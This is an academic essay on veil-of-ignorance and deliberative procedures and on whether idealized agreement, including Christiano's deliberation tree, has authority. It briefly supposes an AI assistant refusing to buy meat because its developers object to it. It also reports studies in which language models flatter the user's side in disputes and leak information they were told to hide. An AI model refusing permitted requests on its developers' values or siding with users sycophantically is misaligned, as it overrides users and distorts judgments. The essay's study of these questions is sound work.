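Huang and colleagues conclude that the exercise eliminated self-serving bias among older participants. The middle columns support this, although only 37 people over 60 did the exercise. But the last column shows that the youngest participants were much keener than the oldest to save the younger patient, even though everyone imagined the same odds. If they had not known their own age, they would have had no reason to answer differently because of it. Older people may value the years after 65 more because they know what those years are like, which would be experience rather than bias. Either way, the participants still knew how old they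 were, just as the hotel owner would still know that she is rich.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results. But the exercise almost guarantees such findings. Someone with a 50% chance of being each patient can expect 7.5 more years of life if the doctor saves the older one and 27.5 if the doctor saves the younger. Anyone who accepts these odds and judges by expected years of life will favour the younger patient. Rawls did not allow his parties to know any such odds, so these experiments test Harsanyi's version of the veil.

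In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) went back to hiding a real fact. Across five online studies, 2,508 people played a game in which they earned money by harvesting trees, some from much denser fields than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help the players with the worst fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the best. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others did not.

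In the two largest studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil as without it. For example, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise a 50% chance to 72%. The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off and had benefited would now lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30% of the others.

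Participants' explanations suggest that the veil did more than make them cautious. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk for 6.5%. This fits Okin's view of the veil as an exercise in thinking about everyone better than Rawls's picture of parties who each pursue their own interests. However, participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have been looking for a respectable reason.

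The veil in this experiment hid very little. Participants knew their real incomes and politics, but not which field they would have in a short game. The bonus in the first study was at most £1.50. The result suggests that people choose more impartially when they don't know a particular stake they have. It doesn't show whether the hotel owner could set aside beliefs she has formed over decades.

### Experiments on language models

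Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents, which played university students, discussed the four rules in turn and voted. They then varied the agents' models and language.

| Groups | Average with a floor | Highest minimum | Another rule | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 human groups | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 33 AI groups, main experiment | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
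| 33 AI groups, American models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 33 AI groups, Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 AI groups, English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 AI groups, Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 34 AI groups, Spanish | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the main experiment the agents favoured the same rule as the students and reached agreement more often. But with Chinese models almost as many groups chose the highest minimum as chose that rule, and with Spanish-speaking agents nearly half the groups failed to agree. A veil is supposed to remove the influence of facts that should not matter, and the language of the discussion is surely one of them. The agents' payoffs were also symbolic, so they had no income to win or lose, and they may have learned from their training data what Rawls argued and what the students chose. So the match with the students' choice does not show that ignorance made the agents impartial.

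Neuman hopes that a language model might be impartial for a different reason, because it has learned from the writing of many kinds of people and has no wealth or family of its own. He calls this a "view from everywhere". He also warns that educated and English-speaking people wrote much more of that text than others did, and that developers train models to sound fair. A model that recommends economy B might be following the difference principle or only giving the kind of answer its trainers rewarded.

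*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports an experiment that is more useful for designing a tree. Christian and Mazor gave two models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, 65 decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the applicant's race and gender to make 520 versions. They also recorded each model's answer when the description left out race and gender, which shows what it would decide when it actually doesn't know them. The table gives the average distance from that blind answer, measured in the logarithm of the odds of "yes", where zero would be a perfect match.

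| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The full description only | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| The full description, then one without race and gender | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' average preference for particular groups, but each instruction moved individual answers further from the blind answers. Models sometimes overcorrected. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 initially favoured men, then favoured women by a wider margin when instructed to answer as if the applicant's gender were unknown.

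Consulting a fresh copy worked much better. When Christian and Mazor showed the models the answer a copy had given without information about race or gender, both usually adopted it, and the preference for particular groups was no longer detectable. This is very close to one node asking another a question. It works because the biasing fact was in the question and could be left out of the copy's version. The same method can't remove the hotel owner's knowledge of her wealth, because that is in her memory and every copy of her has it.

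The same experiment supports hiding who is asking, at least if the nodes in the deliberation tree are language models. Christian and Mazor described 60 disputes, over matters such as an overhanging tree, and told the models which side the user was on. Both models strongly favoured the user on average. This bias was much weaker, but still present, when they saw the verdict of a copy that had not been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. A top node that knows whose interests are at stake could be just as selective about the replies it accepts.

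The models were also unreliable at writing questions for their copies. When GPT-4.1 had to ignore race and gender, the pronouns in its questions revealed the person's gender about a third of the time. Some questions described the case without asking for a decision, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. Both models are now well behind the best, and better ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But any designer who relies on nodes to hide facts from one another still has to check what the questions reveal.

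### Who chooses the question

Even if deliberators are perfectly impartial, the person who sets their question can influence the answer. Weidinger and colleagues offered two principles, and most people behind the veil chose the one that helped the worst-off. Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered students four, and only one group in 34 chose to maximize the lowest income. The tasks differed in other ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that the students could protect the worst-off by setting an income floor, while people in Weidinger's tree-harvesting task had no such compromise. Rawls has the same kind of influence over his parties because he gives them a short list of principles to choose from.

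In a deliberative poll, participants choose what to ask the experts, but the final questionnaire covers only the organizers' proposals. If it includes raising pensions but not paying pensioners' rent, the results cannot show that most participants would have preferred help with rent. Members of the advisory board have opposing interests, so they are likely to object to a slanted questionnaire, but they are less likely to notice a missing option that none of them wants. Habermas's ideal speech situation avoids this problem because anyone can introduce any proposal at any time, though this is one reason the discussion may never finish.

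Whoever writes a tree's root question has similar power. The question "How should the country reduce its spending on pensions?" assumes that spending should be reduced. The top node can reject this assumption, but a copy further down may see only "How much would a later retirement age save?" She can answer that correctly without learning that the need for cuts could be disputed. If the hotel owner asks only how many firms would close under B, even accurate replies will favour C, much as questions about money missed the daughter in hiding.

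A designer could include the root question in every question, so that any node could object to it. But this would undo a veil that depends on hiding the problem from the nodes. Copies that judge the Orins and the Taves without knowing who those groups are cannot check whether the top node described them fairly.

Wording matters as well. In their last study, Weidinger and colleagues showed the two principles as bar charts labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil no longer had a detectable effect on choices. The study had 235 participants, which may have been too few to detect one. The review *Moral Decision Making* describes a clearer case, in which people who considered a self-driving car's crash from the perspectives of both the passenger and a pedestrian consistently preferred to save more lives, but those who saw only the passenger's perspective did not.

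The designer of a tree can put the same question in a hundred different ways and compare the answers, whereas the organizers of a poll would have to divide their sample to do this. If "tax high incomes more" and "let high earners keep less of their pay" led to different conclusions, the designer would know that the wording had affected the judgment. But if the hotel owner writes all hundred versions herself, they may share an assumption she has never noticed.

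### Persuasion without good reasons

Habermas's ban on coercion protects people from threats and bribes but not from persuasive falsehoods, because it concerns how people treat one another, not whether what they say is true. A sincere economist might misread a table and tell the group that youth unemployment rose in every country that increased pensions by a tenth. If no one present knows the figures, they may all accept the claim. Habermas relies on someone bringing the right figures later.

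If an economist misreads a table during a deliberative poll, an expert on the other side has a motive to find the mistake before the weekend ends, and the moderators make sure that participants hear opposing arguments. This protects well against errors that one side wants to expose, but much less well against errors that both experts share. Participants may also be unable to tell which of two confident experts has read the table correctly.

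The tree has no opposing side unless one copy asks another to play one. Christiano hopes that closer scrutiny will catch harmful answers. This seems reasonable for a misread table, because a copy can look at the table again. Scrutiny is less reliable against an argument that appeals to something the template person wants to believe, because the copy who checks the argument wants to believe the same thing. An example is the claim that hotel owners deserve the credit for every job in their hotels.

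Searching many proposals makes the problem worse. Suppose the checks catch 99.99% of misleading proposals. If nodes consider ten misleading proposals, the chance that any gets through is about 0.1%. If they consider a million, about 100 get through, and the top node picks whichever proposal looks best. The checks must therefore become more reliable as the search grows. A deliberative poll avoids this because its participants consider only a few proposals, which people with opposing interests have already read.

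A designer could also restrict what nodes may send one another. If every reply had to be "yes" or "no", no copy could pass on a seductive essay, or an answer like Christiano's V that makes its readers repeat it. Twenty such replies are still enough to pick one proposal from a list of a million. But a copy who realizes that the question is mistaken, or who thinks of a proposal that is not on the list, cannot explain this. The node above would also receive a verdict without the reasons, so it could not check them. The restriction protects only that node, because the copy who read the essay may already believe it, in which case her "yes" will be wrong.

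For a similar reason, a veil can make people easier to mislead. The hotel owner's experience biases her towards economy C, but it would also help her recognize a false claim that no hotel would close under B. If the designer removes her memories of running a business, her copies will have less reason to favour the rich, but they will have to take other people's word for how businesses behave.

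## Whether the result of an idealized procedure has authority

Suppose a designer has avoided all these problems, so the deliberators are impartial, the question is fair, and nobody has misled anyone. They recommend economy B, which gives the three groups incomes of 8, 10 and 12. A surgeon who would have 21 under economy C asks why she has to accept this. She never chose behind a veil, joined the discussion, attended the polling weekend or saw inside the tree of deliberators.

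### An agreement that nobody made

One answer is that she would have agreed to B under the right conditions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked this kind of answer in *The Original Position* (1973). He assumed for the sake of argument that Rawls's parties would choose Rawls's principles, and asked why that should matter to actual people. If the surgeon had signed a contract, her signature would be a reason to hold her to it, even if she had misjudged her own interests. An imagined contract gives no such reason, Dworkin argued, because it is "no contract at all".

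Dworkin imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, but nobody asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday would not make it fair for a court to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The surgeon can similarly object to being held to B, which she would have accepted only because the veil hid her talents from her.

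A defender of Rawls might reply that the surgeon's talents are not like the price of a painting, because nobody should rely on their own talents when choosing principles of justice. Dworkin answers that if the rules that lead to C are plainly unfair, we can reject them for that reason, without asking what anyone would choose. If they are not plainly unfair, the veil does more than block unfair proposals, because it also changes which rules it is in the surgeon's interest to choose. Her choice behind the veil then shows nothing about her actual interests.

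Dworkin allows that an imagined agreement can draw attention to a reason. Suppose two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests abandoning the hand, and the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player might naturally reply that the other would have accepted a rule of abandoning the hand in such a case if asked before the game. But the rule's fairness does not depend on whether he would have accepted it, and if he can show that it is unfair, the imagined agreement gives him no separate reason to abandon the hand.

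In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Rawls similarly says that the original position should interest us because we accept its conditions, or could be persuaded to. Dworkin concludes that the original position is one of the main products of Rawls's theory rather than its foundation.

The original position can still help the surgeon work out what her own views imply. She may accept that talents are undeserved, that principles should be public, and that people must be able to live with them permanently, without seeing what these conditions imply together. But she can reject the result if she rejects any condition it depends on, and the step from C to B depends on a disputed rule for choosing when the odds are unknown.

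Actual agreements also depend on reasons. Hill (2001), in *Hypothetical Consent in Kantian Constructivism*, points out that "He consented and so it is permissible" relies on a practice that gives consent this effect, and we can ask whether the practice is justified. Actual and imagined agreements are similar in this respect, but within a justified practice, signing a contract changes what the surgeon owes and imagining her signature does not.

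### What this leaves of the deliberation tree

The defence that the procedure only displays reasons works less well for Christiano's tree. Anyone can enter the original position by arguing under its restrictions, but nobody can follow the work of a billion nodes. The tree's answer could include an argument, but an argument that convinces the surgeon would be just as good if a stranger had written it.

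Dworkin mentions a case in which imagined consent does matter. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and wonders whether the man would agree to a transfusion if awake. A machine that acts for a woman all day is in a similar position, because it cannot ask her about every decision. Because it is managing her affairs, what she would have said carries some weight.

The doctor, however, wants to know what this man would say with his present beliefs. If he carries a card refusing blood on religious grounds, the doctor cannot override it by arguing that he would lose his faith after a thousand years of reflection. The tree's answer may be just as far from a woman's present opinions. The further it is from them, the less it resembles her consent, and the more its authority needs some other basis.

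### Why the conditions should be ideal

*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics*, a 2006 blog post, considers the view that an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. On that view, nobody can be mistaken about what is wrong for them, so they have nothing to learn by reflecting. That is a good reason not to stop at people's present opinions, and many philosophers therefore appeal to what a person would approve of or want under better conditions.

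Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why idealized conditions are better. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument, which uses the example of a watch. We change a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the right time. If the right time were by definition whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it. Someone who thinks reflection discovers truths that don't depend on it can similarly say that people should be calm and well informed because this helps them discover those truths. This explanation isn't available to someone who thinks reflection is what makes answers right.

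Enoch considers other explanations. One is that ideal conditions lead to the answers we find plausible, but he thinks that is not enough to support a theory, because many rival theories could fit the same answers. Another is that people ordinarily trust informed judgments more than uninformed ones, but Enoch replies that they do so because they assume there is a correct answer.

Sobel defends idealization for questions about what is good for a person. A woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would have, so wanting the thing itself requires better information. Sobel compares this to a careful ice cream tasting in which participants clear their palates between flavours. The organizers want each taster to have an accurate impression of every flavour, so that the taster's response can settle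 which one he or she likes best. They can do this without knowing which flavour ought to win.

This explains why someone with a constitutive view might still want better conditions, but only conditions that give a more accurate picture of the options. Such conditions are sometimes impossible to meet. Sobel had earlier pointed out that nobody can compare all their possible first kisses from experience, because after one kiss, no other can be the first. Enoch answered Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

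*Normative Reasons* defends idealization by comparing values with colours. Even if a thing's colour depends on how it looks to people, we can still say that they should look at it in suitable conditions, since a red lamp can mislead us about the colour of a white shirt. The comparison is less helpful for Sen's example of three children who each claim a flute, because impartial people may still disagree about who should have it, however good the conditions are.

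### Enoch's question and the four procedures

Sobel's answer does not suit Rawls, because the veil of ignorance takes information away. Rawls can instead defend the veil as fair because it stops free and equal people from exploiting their advantages. But the parties' choice behind the veil cannot justify this defense, since that choice has authority only if the veil is already justified.

Habermas can use the watch explanation for factual claims, because he came to treat agreement as a sign of truth. For moral norms, he can adapt Sobel's reply. The members of the group discussing support for elderly parents did not know how their norm would affect a daughter in hiding, and open discussion helped them understand the effect better. But that understanding does not explain why they should give her interests equal weight.

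The briefing and the experts in a deliberative poll are meant to bring participants closer to their full-consideration attitudes, so the poll itself raises no special difficulty. We can still ask why a person's full-consideration attitude matters more than their current one. Sobel's reply fits well here, since participants learn what each proposal would do. But the reply shows at most what is good for each participant, not why the surgeon should pay a tax that others favour.

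The watch explanation is enough to justify the tree's answer to a chess problem. For pensions, the tree mainly adds more thought, which does not show a rich woman what it is like to live on 6. Sobel mentions another justification that applies to thought as well as information: people have good reason to prefer what they would want if they were more rational. But that supports careful reasoning and not stability, since the man who always writes down the first thing in his head has perfectly stable answers and has not become more rational.

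Enoch makes an exception for theorists who want to revise our ordinary idea of value rather than describe it. Christiano could use this exception, because he was looking for a precise goal for a machine. He could say that a machine that acted on a person's first reactions would often do things the person soon regretted. His definition would then be a tool, and critics could reject it if it led to bad results even when applied perfectly.

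### Value judgments inside the conditions

Each of the four procedures relies on terms that already contain value judgments. Rawls appeals to reasonable citizens, Habermas to the better argument, and Fishkin to balanced information. Christiano hopes that systems modelled on the tree will reflect a person's enlightened judgment, at least when the person is "suitably prudent and wise". A critic can object that each procedure therefore assumes part of what it should establish.

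The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this description of Rawls and locates the moral content of the original position in the restrictions on the parties' choice. Hill finds something similar in Kant. The test of whether we could reasonably will a principle as a universal law does not specify what would make it unreasonable to do so.

This kind of circle is often harmless. A pensioners' union and an employers' association may disagree about pensions but agree that a briefing presents both sides properly, so they can use it without first settling their dispute. The circle also matters little if the aim is only to show how our judgments fit together, as in reflective equilibrium.

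It does matter when the condition tacitly includes the disputed judgment. Suppose the organizers call a briefing balanced only if it leaves out proposals they consider extreme, including one to abolish private pensions. The participants' failure to choose that proposal would then be no evidence against it, because they never considered it. Habermas has the same problem if "better argument" means one that gives everyone's interests equal weight, a requirement the aristocrat would dispute.

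Christiano's formula itself avoids such words, but the judgment about wisdom returns when someone has to choose the template person.

Suppose a committee must choose either the hotel owner or a retired nurse as the template person, and asks each woman's tree which of them is wiser. Each tree might name its own template. The committee could consult a third person's tree, but it would first have to decide whether that person was wise enough to ask.

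This difficulty does not arise if the nurse wants a machine to manage her savings as she would on reflection, because her question already determines whose copies to use. She may still wonder whether her own considered judgment is any good. If the committee wants a definition of the right pension policy for everyone, the choice of person settles much of what the definition was meant to settle. When that choice is arbitrary or disputed, the formula still gives a precise answer but does not show why anyone else should accept it.

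### Deferring to a discussion one did not share

Suppose 45% of the participants in a deliberative poll support a pension rise at the start, the same share as in the country, and 60% support it at the end. Parliament has promised to do whatever the participants decide. A bus driver who did not take part, and so read no briefing and heard no experts, opposed the rise before the poll and still opposes it afterwards.

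In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), Lafont objects to giving authority to deliberative polls and other mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of a larger public. She argues that other citizens would have to defer blindly to decisions whose reasons they had not considered. She thinks deliberation makes laws legitimate partly by convincing the people who must obey them. In *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), she treats not having to defer blindly as a minimal condition of self-government.

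She argues that neither of the main defences of making the participants' decision binding succeeds, though she recognizes why some people want it to be binding. If the whole country had to approve the decision in a referendum, most voters would not know what the participants had learned, and the benefit of deliberation might disappear.

The first defence is that participants reach better decisions. If that is what matters, there is no obvious reason for them to resemble the public. Foreigners with relevant knowledge might do better, and organizers could exclude people likely to be biased, as courts do when they select juries. The argument would also count against elections, where people vote in secret and don't have to deliberate.

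Even if the participants are like the rest of us, the driver would probably still have opposed the rise if he had taken part in the weekend. He was an opponent, and if no supporter changed sides, 15 of every 55 opponents did, or about 27%. A poll can show what a majority of the public would think without showing that any particular person would agree.

Fishkin replies that the difference between the participants and the public is the solution rather than the problem, since most people will never study the issue closely. Other defenders of mini-publics point out that everyone has to defer to someone on most subjects, so what matters is whether people use their own judgment about whom to trust and how far. Some argue that a system of several mini-publics with real power could encourage debate in the wider public.

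These replies are fairly persuasive when citizens can check how a poll worked. The driver can look up who attended, read the briefing, and ask a participant who shared his doubts what changed her mind. If he then trusts the result, he is not deferring blindly. But he has a good reason to distrust it if he finds that the briefing left out the cost to people on his income.

The driver could check much less of a deliberation tree. The ten-level tree that Christiano discussed has so many nodes that reading each for one minute would take over 2,000 years. He could follow a single chain of questions from top to bottom in ten steps, choosing the most suspicious branch each time, but only if the tree existed. A program can predict the top answer without working out the answers at the lower nodes. If he asked it to predict those answers too, he would be using the program to check itself.

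The driver would also find nobody like himself in the tree, unless he was the template person. If he was, and the tree advised him about his own savings, he would be deferring to a conclusion he might have reached himself. He would still be deferring blindly, but not to anyone else's authority.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, apply Lafont's objection to AI systems that summarize a group's views. They compare these summaries with voting. A voter knows that her ballot counts the same as everyone else's, but someone who contributes a paragraph to an AI summary cannot see how the language model weighs it against a thousand others. She also cannot hold the model responsible as she could a politician. Revel and Pénigaud therefore want people to use such summaries as a compass to help them decide where to go, and never as binding decisions.

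They add that people may stop contesting a system they believe is wiser than they are. This is a particular danger for something called "enlightened judgment". The driver may have noticed a real mistake about bus drivers' pensions, but others could tell him he would see things differently after a million years of thought.

### Coming closer to an ideal

Nobody can carry out any of these ideals perfectly. When some of an ideal's conditions remain unmet, meeting one more can make the result worse. Economists call this the problem of second best.

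For example, suppose a pension rise would cost 50 million. An employers' expert exaggerates and says 70, while a union expert says 30. Participants who split the difference arrive at 50. If the organizers persuade only the union expert to be accurate, the participants will settle on 60, which is further from the truth even though the discussion was more honest.

Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, describes a similar problem with ideal discussion. Perfectly rational people with unlimited time might settle every conflict by talking until they agreed. People who try this with only an hour may settle nothing, or give in to the loudest person. A vote, or even a coin toss, could be better, although neither resembles an ideal discussion.

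The table compares three ways of approaching an ideal.

| | Public discussion | Weekend poll | Tree built from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does well | Anyone can raise a new point | Balanced information and moderated groups | Far more checking than people have time for |
| What it lacks | Equal attention to every speaker, and enough time | An open agenda and a place for everyone affected | Different participants and perfect copies |
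| An apparent improvement | Longer meetings | A more detailed briefing | More levels |
| How it could backfire | People with jobs or children leave, and the most persistent decide | Participants become surer of their choice, although the list omits the best option | Errors in the predictions have more chances to spread |

Suppose each level of predictions in recursive human deliberation has a 2% chance of introducing an error that no other node corrects. The chance of avoiding all such errors is about 82% with ten levels and about 36% with fifty. The larger tree looks more like the ideal, but its answer is better only if the extra thought improves it more than the extra errors harm it.

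We can measure this for chess problems because we can check the answers. Nobody knows what the ideal tree's answer to a question about pensions would be, so the builders can only show that their methods worked on other questions. That is some evidence that the methods work for pensions too, provided that questions about pensions don't require a kind of judgment that chess problems don't test.

Southwood also considers what we should ask ideal people. He borrows the example of a squash player who is such a bad loser that she will punch her opponent if she tries to shake hands. A perfectly rational version of her would shake hands, but the real player should go and cool off. She therefore needs to know what her ideal self would want her to do, rather than what it would do in her place.

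Southwood adapts this to agreements by asking which principles ideal deliberators would agree to live by if they had our faults and circumstances. One danger is that they would ask too little of us. For example, if they knew that almost no rich people gave enough to those in desperate need, they might settle for a smaller contribution. Southwood replies that they should ask whether we would still give too little if we had agreed to give enough, rather than whether we give enough now.

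The tree can give advice in this way if its question describes the actual situation. A government could ask what a divided parliament should do about a pension fund by Friday, instead of what perfectly patient people would do. The question must also distinguish what members of parliament cannot do from what they prefer not to do. Otherwise the nodes may treat the members' stubbornness as a fact that everyone else has to accommodate.

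### Fair agreement and AI

Gabriel gives another reason to seek fair moral principles for AI rather than true ones. Even if someone found the true moral theory, evidence and argument alone would probably not convince everyone else, so building it into powerful machines would impose one group's values on the rest. People may accept the same fair principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

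Human rights are one candidate, because people from many traditions support them. But Gabriel argues that rights against being harmed have wide support and leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. He also discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy. Interpretations of these principles differed between documents, and few of the documents came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

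Gabriel also suggests that people choosing behind a veil of ignorance would want AI to be safe, would probably want opportunities for human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Dworkin's objection applies here too, since nobody has made this choice. The case for safety is strong because nearly everyone has reason to want it, but limiting inequality is more disputed, and imagining the choice does not settle that dispute.

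*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines whether the public, rather than moral experts, should choose an AI system's values. Because we cannot be sure which moral views are correct, experts cannot justify their choice by showing that it is right. Supporters of democracy hope to justify the choice politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

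Part of the dispute concerns what counts as a democratic method. Steingrüber and Baum report that Schuster and Kilov argue that current proposals, such as collecting many people's moral judgments, training models on human feedback, and giving a model a written list of principles, are not really democratic. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are ways of putting values into a system, and that either experts or the public could choose the values. This seems right, and a similar point applies to the deliberation tree, since either an expert panel or an electorate could choose its template person.

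Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for democracy is that it might prevent illegitimate coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers object to eating it. This coerces nobody if the user can easily go to a shop or switch to another assistant, but if everyone has to shop through that assistant, its developers have gained power over what people eat. Experts could therefore avoid coercion without holding a vote if they made sure people could choose between systems with different values.

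Democratic methods also need justification. A rule that every vote counts equally contains a moral judgment, and Steingrüber and Baum call the need to defend such rules a bootstrapping problem. People may also agree on so little that someone has to add further rules, which brings back the risk of coercion. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and safeguards against AI monopolies.

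An actual vote would answer part of Dworkin's objection. An imagined agreement authorizes nothing, but citizens who voted to let a tree advise their government would have authorized its use. They would still be voting for a procedure without knowing its answers, so their consent would mean more if they could reject a particular answer or stop using the tree.

Under a proposal called resource-rational contractualism, an AI system would use less demanding methods to estimate what everyone would agree to, because finding out usually takes too much time and too many resources. The system might follow familiar rules in ordinary cases and reason more carefully about how people would bargain when a case was unusual or the stakes were high. For example, a system managing a pharmacy queue could serve people in order of arrival but let someone having an asthma attack go first.

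In that case almost everybody would agree, and the reason is obvious. When people want different things, an agreement is harder to estimate, and there may be no single answer. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options, which could be low, medium and high pensions. Four voters rank them low, medium, high. Two rank them medium, high, low, and one ranks them high, medium, low. Low pensions win if we count only first choices. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, medium pensions win by nine points to eight. A system that reports what these people would agree to needs a way of counting, and the four who want low pensions have good reason to ask who chose it.
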